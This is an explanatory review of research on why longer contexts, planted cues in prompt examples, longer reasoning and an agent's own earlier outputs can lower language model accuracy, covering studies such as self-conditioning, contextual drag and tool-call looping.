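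Their evidence about where the learning happens is stronger. Besides attention, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are linked to stored facts in earlier research. Relevant documents in fine-tuning and longer windows in pretraining both shifted the balance of the gradients from the feed-forward layers towards attention. The researchers then fine-tuned three of the smaller Qwen3 models on eight relevant documents, updating either only attention or only the feed-forward layers. Accuracy with supporting documents was 2 to 9 points higher when they updated only attention, and accuracy with misleading ones was 6 to 12 points lower. Without documents, the difference was only 2 or 3 points, and it was significant in just one model.

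### Dependence on context and false cues

The earlier chapters of a book are legitimate evidence about its later words, and a document that supports the correct answer is legitimate evidence for that answer. The study therefore shows that models come to depend on relevant history, but not that they pick up spurious correlations from it.

In training, choosing the answer that the documents favoured worked whenever the documents were relevant. This rule then became a spurious correlation in the researchers' tests, where misleading documents made it fail. The imitator in the slot-machine example made a similar mistake when it relied on its own pulls because the expert's had been reliable. In both cases, the history was reliable during training, and nothing in the data taught the model when to stop relying on it.

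This supports part of the long-history argument, since a model can learn to rely too heavily on its history without any coincidence in the data. More text of the same kind would not obviously correct this, but it might help to include text in which documents are sometimes wrong, which a large and varied collection probably contains. The pretraining experiments used only long books, and the fine-tuning data contained no misleading documents, so neither tests the scale argument's claim about variety.

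### The best window for a given amount of data

A shortage of data offers another explanation for a best window length. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, split the loss of a model with window l, trained on D tokens, into two parts:

loss = (lowest possible loss with window l) + A(l) / D^α(l)

The lowest possible loss falls as the context window grows. A trained model's loss exceeds this minimum by an amount that shrinks as training data are added. It shrinks more slowly for long windows because α, which sets the rate, decreases as the window length l grows.

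Shi and colleagues explain this geometrically. They treat each history as a point in a space whose dimensions are the features that matter for prediction. A model does well on a new history if a similar one occurred in training, and with D training examples in d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to D^(−1/d). With 10 dimensions, a thousand times more data halves that distance. With 20 dimensions, the same increase reduces it by only about 30%. Longer histories have more dimensions, so they need more data. This version of the coverage argument counts only the differences between histories that matter for prediction.

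On this account, the best window is the length at which one more token does as much harm as good, and it should grow with the amount of data. The stated assumptions don't quite guarantee either result. For the best window to grow, more data must slow the rate at which the gap grows with the window. If A is constant, that happens only when ln D is greater than 1/α, which takes about 22,000 tokens when α is 0.1 but about 485 million when α is 0.05. The longest window may also be the best, as the scale argument implies. This happens with constant A and enough data in a version of the theory where each dimension adds the same amount of information and the number of dimensions has a ceiling.

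Shi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, with half the usual number of layers, on between 200 and 750 million tokens of long web documents. As expected, for each amount of data, the loss on held-out text from the same source fell and then rose as the context window grew, and the best window was longer when there was more data. They found the same pattern in an artificial task with more than 500 random bits of history, where each answer depended on two of the bits and most answers needed only the first 100. The networks in that task did not use attention, and such networks can need far more examples to ignore irrelevant inputs.

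Long histories also hurt the robot policies in the MIT study less when the policies had more demonstrations. But Shi and colleagues' language experiments used very little data by current standards, and the results don't establish the best window length for trillions of tokens. *Context Scaling* (November 2026), an overview, lists only laws that relate window length to performance in particular tasks or settings.

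A shortage of data could also explain part of the decline that Uzunoglu and colleagues saw, since unrelated text adds nothing worth learning and on its own would leave the curve flat. They regard the two explanations as complementary. Training the same models on more books would help to separate them, because the best window should get longer if a shortage of data contributes to the decline. They kept the amount of text fixed and leave models above 750 million parameters to future work.

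### Larger models and mixed lengths

Long windows can also hurt the performance of somewhat larger models. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, using windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Shorter windows generally gave better scores on nine standard tests. This remained true when the researchers removed the model's position information and when they prevented the model from attending to other documents in the same window.

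One result from Zhu and colleagues conflicts with the stitched-window control. Web pages are often short, so a long window usually holds several unrelated ones. Hiding all but the current page improved prediction at every window length, which suggests that unrelated text does some harm. They note that hiding the other pages also shortens the average history, and they suspect that the shorter history explains much of the improvement.

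The proposed remedy is to start with a window of 32 tokens and lengthen it gradually during training. The table compares three ways of training a billion-parameter model for a final window of 32,000 tokens, each on 100 billion tokens of text. Scores are average accuracy in percent.

| Window during training | Standard tests | Long-input tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 throughout | 50.7 | 9.7 |
| 4,000 for 97 billion tokens, then 32,000 | 52.9 | 2.7 |
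| Gradual increase from 32 to 32,000 | 54.3 | 13.5 |

The gradual schedule was better on both kinds of test, so a model can have a long final window without doing worse on short inputs. With a final window of 8,000 tokens, the gain on standard tests rose from 1.1 points for a model with 120 million parameters to 3.5 for one with 3 billion. The MIT group's robot policies also benefited from starting with short histories. Zhu and colleagues found that the schedule made attention more concentrated, but they did not test whether it changed which cues the models used.

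Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared short-window and long-window versions of published models, Microsoft's Phi-3 (4,000 and 128,000 tokens) and OLMo 3 (8,000 and 65,000 tokens), at sizes from 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The long-window version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. However, developers made the long-window versions by training the models further, and that extra training may have damaged earlier skills regardless of window length.

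Other researchers have extended the context window with little loss on short tasks. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports that further training on long inputs alone lowered the average on short tasks only from 66.5 to 65.5. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no average loss on short tasks. These averages may not reflect changes in what the models rely on.

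Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on five data sets, two with short texts and three with long ones. On short tasks, the models trained on long texts averaged about 58%, compared with 53% and 57% for the two trained on short texts. The data sets differed in content as well as length, so length may not be the reason. When the text in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned earlier, training on long texts made it more likely to follow the prompt, and training on short texts made it more likely to rely on its stored knowledge. Training on a mix of long and short texts reduced both biases.

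*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a related dependence in models fine-tuned to learn new facts from passages of text. The later a fact appeared in a passage, the worse the models answered questions about it, which suggests that they had tied the fact to the text before it. More training steps did not help, and among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the problem was worse in the larger ones.

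## Language models given longer prompts

Training a separate model for each context window takes a lot of compute, and the results don't directly show which cues the models use. Researchers can use less compute by taking a trained language model and editing its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Many of these experiments rely on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The examples act as a very small training set written by the researcher, who can plant a false cue in them and then reverse it.

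### Planted cues

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and every positive one ends with the sentence "This is a shortcut." A model could match these labels either by judging what each review means or by looking for that sentence. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave six models prompts like this, then added the sentence to test texts with the other label. On one set of reviews, the accuracy of GPT-2 large fell from 63% to 11%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been following the sentence. The accuracy of OPT-13B, a much better classifier, fell from 96% to 62% on another set.

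The extra sentence did not do this just by making the texts harder to understand. Adding it only to the examples changed the accuracy of the four OPT models by less than five points, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than four.

A model could pick up the cue from a single example. In prompts with eight examples, planting the sentence in one of them did more harm than planting it in four. The harm also shrank as Tang and colleagues increased the number of examples from two to eight.

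Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that more examples usually strengthened models' reliance on a different cue, the length of the text. They chose the longest texts in a data set for one label and the shortest for the other, and compared each model's accuracy on short and long test texts. The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and typically grew as they added more, up to 32. On one data set, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce the bias. Greater differences in length cannot explain the growth, because they chose the most extreme texts first and larger sets of examples therefore had slightly less extreme lengths.

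The two cues probably behave differently because a strange sentence stands out in a single example, while a difference in length shows only across several. Extra examples also give a model more evidence about the real task, which may be why the harm shrank in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

In both studies, nearly every example fits the false rule as well as the true one, so adding more does little to show which rule is right. Recordings from a single city with yellow kerbs have the same weakness. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this directly by asking models with 30 and 235 billion parameters to complete pairs such as a country and a sport. Some prompts gave ambiguous examples, and others gave examples that identified the intended relation. With the same number of examples, accuracy was consistently higher when the examples identified the relation, and the gap generally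 widened from two examples to eight.

A few clear examples can be enough for a model to infer the intended task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested the small model Gemma-2 2B on prompts in which seven of the ten examples also fitted the rule "copy the input", as "sheep" would in a task of giving plurals. The model was still right 95% of the time. When the researchers removed connections that carry information from one example to another, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the wrong outputs were copies. The model therefore seems to have used the clear examples to interpret the ambiguous ones.

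When the examples in a prompt fit more than one rule, the model's earlier training determines which one it uses. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which GPT models given ambiguous examples tended to classify texts by their sentiment instead of by particular words. That preference fits the scale argument, but Tang and colleagues' results show that a conspicuous cue can override the preference.

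An extreme kind of ambiguous prompt gives every example the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model preferred "dog" more than 12% of the time, although models from all three families in the study could do the task almost perfectly without examples. Qwen3-8B was never right when all eight labels were "cat", but it was right 42% of the time when only seven were.

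In Llama-3.2-1B, another of the models, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but later layers replaced it with "cat", so the examples had not stopped the model from recognising the dog. This is weaker evidence about false cues than a planted sentence gives, because eight identical labels can fairly be read as "always answer cat", and nothing in the prompt shows that "dog" is an allowed answer.

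### Longer reasoning and worse predictors

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their input history includes text they have just produced. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks in which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one task, nine models predicted the grades of 500 real students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from their sleep, study time, stress level and other habits. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with the grades, while several of the other habits have little or no correlation with them.

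The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They asked for more or less of it, using words such as "think harder" and a token limit. They also sampled five answers to each question without specifying a length, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

| Model | Predictions with longer reasoning, on request | Predictions with longer reasoning, by the model's own choice |
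|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Worse | Worse |
| o3-mini | Worse | Worse |
| Claude Opus 4 | Worse | Unclear |
| DeepSeek R1 | Partly worse | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Unclear | Unclear |
| QwQ 32B | Unclear | Unclear |
| o3 | Unclear | No change |
| o4-mini | Unclear | No change |
| Qwen3-32B | Better | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that the average error changed noticeably but the confidence intervals overlapped.

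Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predicted grades mostly followed study hours. As its reasoning grew longer, its predictions got worse, following study hours less and sleep and stress more. Sleep and stress plausibly affect grades, but in this data they predict them much less well than study hours do.

The effect nearly disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades. All the models made smaller errors, and longer reasoning now hurt only o3-mini. In their written reasoning, the models often looked for the students most similar to the one in question and started from their grades. The longer prompts with real data reduced the reliance on poor predictors that longer reasoning had increased.

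This experiment is closer to a real problem than one with a planted sentence, but it isolates the cause less well. The misleading ideas about sleep and stress came from the model's general knowledge, because the prompt without examples contained no grades to learn from. For Opus 4, a clear decline appeared only when the researchers asked for longer reasoning, and that request may itself suggest that the question is harder than it looks.

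Gema and colleagues also put irrelevant material into very easy questions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 chose the length of its own reasoning and the prompt contained five distracting statements, accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. A model may write more because it is already having trouble with the question, so the length may not have caused those errors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less.

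In a variation on this test, the researchers worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles, a false cue that the models must have learned in training. One question began like the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. Irrelevant text can therefore weaken a false cue as well as supply one.

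### Examples that contradict a habit

Examples in a prompt can also counteract false cues from earlier training. Vision-language models have learned that birds have two legs, so they often answer "2" when a picture shows a peacock with three. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added up to 32 worked examples to such questions. The examples showed other animals, some with an unusual number of legs, and the researchers balanced them so that each answer appeared equally often. They also tested questions about colours, shapes, directions and positions.

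With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Across five families of models with roughly 30 billion parameters, accuracy on both kinds of picture together rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

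If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen on ordinary pictures too. Accuracy on those pictures had little room to improve, which weakens this comparison. But Wang and colleagues also found that the examples shifted the models' attention from words like "peacock" towards words like "leg", which supports their explanation.

The habit was sometimes useful. In the counting task, the two large models' accuracy on ordinary animals fell by about 6 to 7 points. A model that knows birds have two legs can answer correctly for almost every real bird, but if it stops using this knowledge, it has to count the legs.

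*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for pictures that contained conflicting cues. Five solved examples showed which cue the answers followed, but they barely changed the models' preferences. The researchers then asked the models to describe the examples and state the rule behind them. For one kind of picture, made by combining components of two images, the models never described more than one of the two objects.

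A difference between the tasks may explain this. A question about the number of legs specifies what to look for, so the examples only have to discourage a shortcut. In the other study, the model had to work out from five examples which cue mattered, and sometimes it did not detect that cue at all. Wang and colleagues likewise found that examples helped little when a model lacked the visual skill the task required.

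Language models can also benefit from examples that contradict a bias. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 texts in which length predicted the label, then counteracted the bias without further training by giving the models 16 examples with the opposite pattern. Liu cites 2024 work by Rishabh Agarwal and others in which prompts with many examples overcame similar biases. Adding examples that repeated the bias did not help Pythia-1B, whose accuracy stayed at 0% when Liu increased the number of examples from eight to 16, all with the same label.

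### Retrieved examples that did harm

Even correct and relevant examples can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested Ministral-3-8B on competition mathematics problems. With no examples, the model answered 87.5% correctly. Accuracy fell to 68.1% when the prompt included three randomly chosen worked solutions to other problems, and to 26.5% when the three solutions were retrieved from similar problems.

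The retrieved solutions came from problems that the model had solved on some attempts and failed on others. These problems were harder and had longer solutions, so the prompt was almost three times as long. To test whether length mattered, Zhang and colleagues used only one retrieved solution, which made the prompt about as long as the one with three random solutions. They also counted how often the model gave the answer to one of the examples instead of to the question.

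| Solutions in the prompt | Average length (tokens) | Correct | Answered an example instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

At equal length, the retrieved solution did no more harm than the random ones. This suggests that the difficulty or similarity of the retrieved problems was not enough to cause the collapse. But cutting the retrieved solutions from three to one also removed two questions that the model could answer by mistake, so the comparison does not separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of competing questions.

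Most of the collapse happened because the model lost track of which question to answer and answered an example instead (last column), not because it learned a bad rule for solving mathematics problems. Excluding those replies, the model was right about 80% of the time with three random solutions or one retrieved solution, and 74% of the time with three retrieved solutions.

The same confusion can distort tests of planted cues. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that two models often answered every example before the actual question, so a program that scored only the first line would record the answer to the first example. Scoring the answer to the actual question changed one average score for a Gemma model from 0.596 to 0.546.

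The collapse was also unusual. In the three other combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested, scores with random and retrieved solutions never differed by more than four points. On the same mathematics problems, Gemma 4 even scored higher with random solutions (77.9%) than with none (67.7%). Some of that gain may come from formatting, because Gemma 4 often failed to mark its final answer in the required way. Its score with no examples rose to about 91% when another model extracted the answers.

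Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found a more widespread but less dramatic problem. They altered the wording or content of examples in sentiment classification, logic and mathematics while keeping every answer correct. The altered examples could still substantially lower accuracy, especially in smaller models, on harder tasks, and when a larger share of the examples was altered.

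### Length without distraction

Zhang and colleagues then tried to vary prompt length without lowering the quality of the examples. For each of 318 mathematics problems, they wrote a paraphrased version that called for the same kind of solution and used it as a worked example. One copy of the example raised accuracy well above the score with no examples. Adding more copies helped further at first, but accuracy eventually fell below the score with no examples.

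They conclude that length alone can cause the decline. This is plausible, since every token in the prompt belongs to a relevant solution, but copying could also explain it. They removed duplicates, including those with identical final answers, so a model that answered the example instead of the question would usually be wrong. Each extra copy might make that mistake more likely, as the extra solutions did with Ministral-3-8B.

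In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used padding that contains no competing question. They put it between the evidence needed to solve each problem and the question itself, and made it less distracting in stages. They mainly tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on mathematics, exam questions, coding, and a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50.

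At first, the padding consisted of essays. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, about as often as without padding, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. When answering, the model did not always use information that it could recite.

The researchers next replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing distracting. The models generally did better than with essays but much worse than with no padding. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy fell by 48 points on the adding task, and Mistral's fell by 30 on school mathematics. In one reply, a model correctly wrote that a variable equalled 100, then wrote that it could not continue because the variable's value was unknown.

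Spaces between the evidence and the question also increase the distance between them. To remove this effect, Du and colleagues moved the spaces to the front of the prompt, so that the question came directly after the evidence. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

In the last version, they masked the padding, blocking all attention to it. The model read the same words as in the short prompt, but with a large gap in position between the evidence and the question. The table shows accuracy without padding and the change, in percentage points, after adding 30,000 masked tokens.

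| Task | Llama, no padding | Change | Mistral, no padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Coding | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so they can't distract the model, dilute its attention, or supply a false cue. The masked test therefore shows that spurious correlations don't cause all of the harm from long inputs.

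The harm from "length alone" probably has two separate causes, and a model could be affected by either one without the other. Both models represent position by the distance between tokens, so if Du and colleagues had put the masked padding at the front, the model's calculations would have been almost the same as for the short prompt. The harm in the masked test must therefore come from the distance between the evidence and the question. When the spaces were at the front and unmasked, that distance was normal, and the harm probably came from the extra tokens taking up attention.

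Du and colleagues link the harm to training that gives models less practice with some positions than with others. If so, the problem is again one of coverage, because text that seldom puts a question 30,000 tokens after its evidence gives a model little practice at connecting the two. More training on text with such long gaps could help without changing the cues the model uses. The cause is less certain in the navigation experiments, because filling the histories with noise added both distance and tokens that the policy could attend to.

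Du and colleagues improved Mistral's accuracy by shortening the prompt. They asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then gave it only the recited text and the question in a new prompt. When the original prompt was padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without padding, it rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so the recitation itself had some benefit. GPT-4o, OpenAI's much stronger model, improved by at most about four points on a standard test with long documents.

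Larger commercial models also withstood the padding better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and about 3 points or less on the other tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics and lost less than 4 points on exam questions and coding. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on exam questions, but only about 5 or 6 on the other tasks. Its exam score fell to about 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

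### Model size

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to follow planted cues. Their average results for the OPT models support this only for some cues and tasks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers reversed the cue.

| Model | Classification, planted word | Classification, planted sentence | Extracting information, planted word |
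|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 4.7 |

With a planted word, the largest model lost the most accuracy in classification and the least in extracting names and dates from text. With a planted sentence, model size made hardly any difference. Schoch and Ji tested OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on the length cue and also found no consistent trend with size.

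Liu reports that larger models respond more strongly to examples with identical labels, but the measurement exaggerates this. It is a model's accuracy with balanced labels minus its accuracy with identical ones. With identical labels, five of the six models scored 0% or 1%, so they could hardly have done worse. Qwen3-8B had the largest gap because it scored 86% with balanced labels, while the others scored between 51% and 70%.

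Experiments with flipped labels give a clearer sign that model size matters. These prompts label every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models do not learn the reversed rule. For Llama 3.1 8B, eight correctly labeled examples raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%. Adding more flipped examples lowered accuracy further, but the model never adopted the reversed meanings. Jerry Wei and others reported in 2023, according to Liu, that larger models can override what they learned in training and follow flipped labels.

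Following flipped labels is a mistake if the labels are errors, but it is the right response if the user wants a new rule. Being able to follow examples over a habit also helped models in Wang and colleagues' picture experiments. The large models did this, while the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters benefited less from the examples and hardly reacted when the researchers shuffled the example answers. On questions about the direction an object faces, 16 examples lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unusual pictures by 11.5 points. When Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on irrelevant documents, the larger models also followed documents more closely than the small ones did.

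Larger models may therefore be more vulnerable to a false cue that runs consistently through the examples, and better at using examples that expose one. Ignoring irrelevant text is a different skill, and stronger models have usually been better at it, as in Du and colleagues' tests with blank spaces. The nine reasoning models that Gema and colleagues tested also stayed accurate on a standard set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, even when they reasoned at length. But general strength did not guarantee resistance, since Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest of the nine, did worse on the fruit-counting questions when it reasoned for longer.

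Size does less to remove cues that a model has already learned in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three versions of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had learned to associate certain features of a prompt with a style of answer. For example, they left out their usual introductory sentence when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The effects were most consistent in the smallest model, but the researchers saw no obvious trend with size.

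## Models that read their own earlier outputs

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in those experiments. When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine, it writes much of its own history. Its mistakes and habits stay in the input at every later step, where they can act as false cues. The copycat problem in robots is a simple case of this.

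### When a guess becomes evidence

In a training text, earlier words are evidence about the author and what the author knew. If a waiter in a transcript says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, they probably are, because waiters have seen the menu, and a model trained on such transcripts learns to make that inference. When the model plays the waiter, it has seen no menu, but its reply enters the history in the same form as a real waiter's, so the model treats it as the same kind of evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors self-delusions.

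Suppose the dish of the day is equally likely to be cheeseburgers or tacos, and waiters in the transcripts name the right one 95% of the time. (All the numbers here are invented.) The dish is tacos, but the model guesses cheeseburgers. If a waiter had said this, the odds of cheeseburgers would rise from 1:1 to 19:1. The customer then objects that it's tacos. Customers in the transcripts are right 80% of the time, so the objection favours tacos 4:1. A model that counts both statements as evidence gives cheeseburgers odds of 19:4, or 83%, so it will probably repeat its mistake. If it also counts the repetition as independent evidence, the odds rise to 361:4, or 99%. The model's guess contained no information about the dish, so the correct probability of tacos after the objection is 80%.

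In theory, the remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, so that the model learns from an action's results but not from having chosen it. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines like those in the earlier imitation learning example. In one run, an imitator that counted its own pulls as if the expert had made them chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20, although that machine paid out only five times.

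Ortega and colleagues show that more recordings of the same kind don't remove the error, which is a difficulty for the scale argument. Even a data set with every possible sequence of actions would contain only actions chosen by someone who knew the hidden fact. The error shrinks as the rest of the input reveals more about that fact, and disappears if the input reveals it fully. Expert labels on the model's own runs, as in DAgger, can also remove it.

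The hidden fact can be a trait of the author, such as their identity or carelessness. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that names the wrong author for a text and then treats its own claim as evidence of who is writing. Similarly, a page of sums with many mistakes probably comes from a careless person who will make more, so a model that predicts such pages well should also make more mistakes as it continues the page.

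### A running total with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and almost all were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on. The researchers scored only the change from the previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong.

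To find out why accuracy declines over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the length and format of the history the same each time. When every earlier answer was correct, any decline had to come from length, and larger models declined less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. As the fraction of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell steadily, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning.

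The planted errors are close to a pure false cue, because the right way to update the total is the same whether earlier answers were right or wrong. The scoring would wrongly penalize a model that noticed an old mistake and corrected the total, but this probably explains little of the decline. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn, so they could seldom have recalculated a total from 100 turns.

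Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer had about the same accuracy at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get answers right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The models also did not refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned, and the history did not include their earlier reasoning. Asking models not trained to reason to work step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

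### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Later work found that reasoning protects models less when the task gives them a reason to read the earlier attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table shows accuracy in percent on hard problems from two mathematics competitions.

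| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The strongest models' scores fell little or not at all, and on a third competition GPT-5 scored about a point higher with a wrong draft. These sets contain only 13 and 21 problems, so small differences mean little.

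Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. Some models recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, solutions written after seeing the wrong draft resembled its structure more than solutions written from scratch did. So the harm can't come only from models mistaking the draft for a good answer.

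The drafts came from a fixed group of models, so most of the models tested were reading another model's work. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly. Its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent answers improved steadily. They then trained that model to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one competition, still short of the 51.9% it reached without a draft. But it also became worse at using correct drafts, so a model that learns to ignore its history loses the benefit of good earlier work.

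A model that does well on a problem can still fail it when the conversation contains earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how closely accuracy on each problem with earlier mistakes correlated with accuracy without them. After two mistakes, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is not significantly different from zero.

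### Repeated actions in long tasks

Agents also fail at long tasks for ordinary reasons. If a task has five stages and an agent completes each one 90% of the time, it will complete all five only 59% of the time, even if its history does no harm. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring what is left over:

horizon residual = ln(success predicted from separate stages / actual success)

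If the agent actually succeeds 40% of the time, the residual is 0.39. A positive residual shows that the whole task is harder than expected from its parts, but Peng and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify the cause.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the best-known example of repetition, in an agent playing the video game Pokémon Blue. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model could accept over a million tokens, so the context had not reached its limit.

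This fits the long-history argument, but the report calls the observation anecdotal, and there are other explanations. An agent stuck on a hard part of the game builds up a long history because it is stuck. The agent may also have lost the record of what it had already tried. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes a description in which the agent replaced its recorded actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. Restarting the agent from the same point in the game with different histories would help separate these explanations.

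Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), a group mostly from Google, later ran similar experiments on other tasks. *DeLoop* defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns exactly what it returned before. The group tested agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks.

| History | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.0% | 31.7% |
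| Summarised whenever it passes 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summarised, after training against loops | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Summarising the agent's own record nearly doubled the number of loops. If that record were their main cause, summarising it should have reduced them. The researchers then deleted only the latest tool call and its result from 300 histories. The agent immediately repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the call and result were left in. Much of the looping under summaries therefore happens because the agent no longer has a record of what it has already done.

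Forgetting does not explain all of the repetition. The agent looped in 29% of runs even with its complete history, and in 25.2% of runs with a summarised history it repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim. Summaries that listed every past action hardly helped. The agent could be copying its earlier calls or failing to find a better action.

The last row of the table shows that the number of loops is a poor measure of the harm. Chen and colleagues trained the agent to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the one it had been repeating. This removed most of the loops but barely changed the number of tasks solved. In Qwen3-32B, the same training cut the share of runs with loops from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised the success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%, so repetition probably did more harm in that model.

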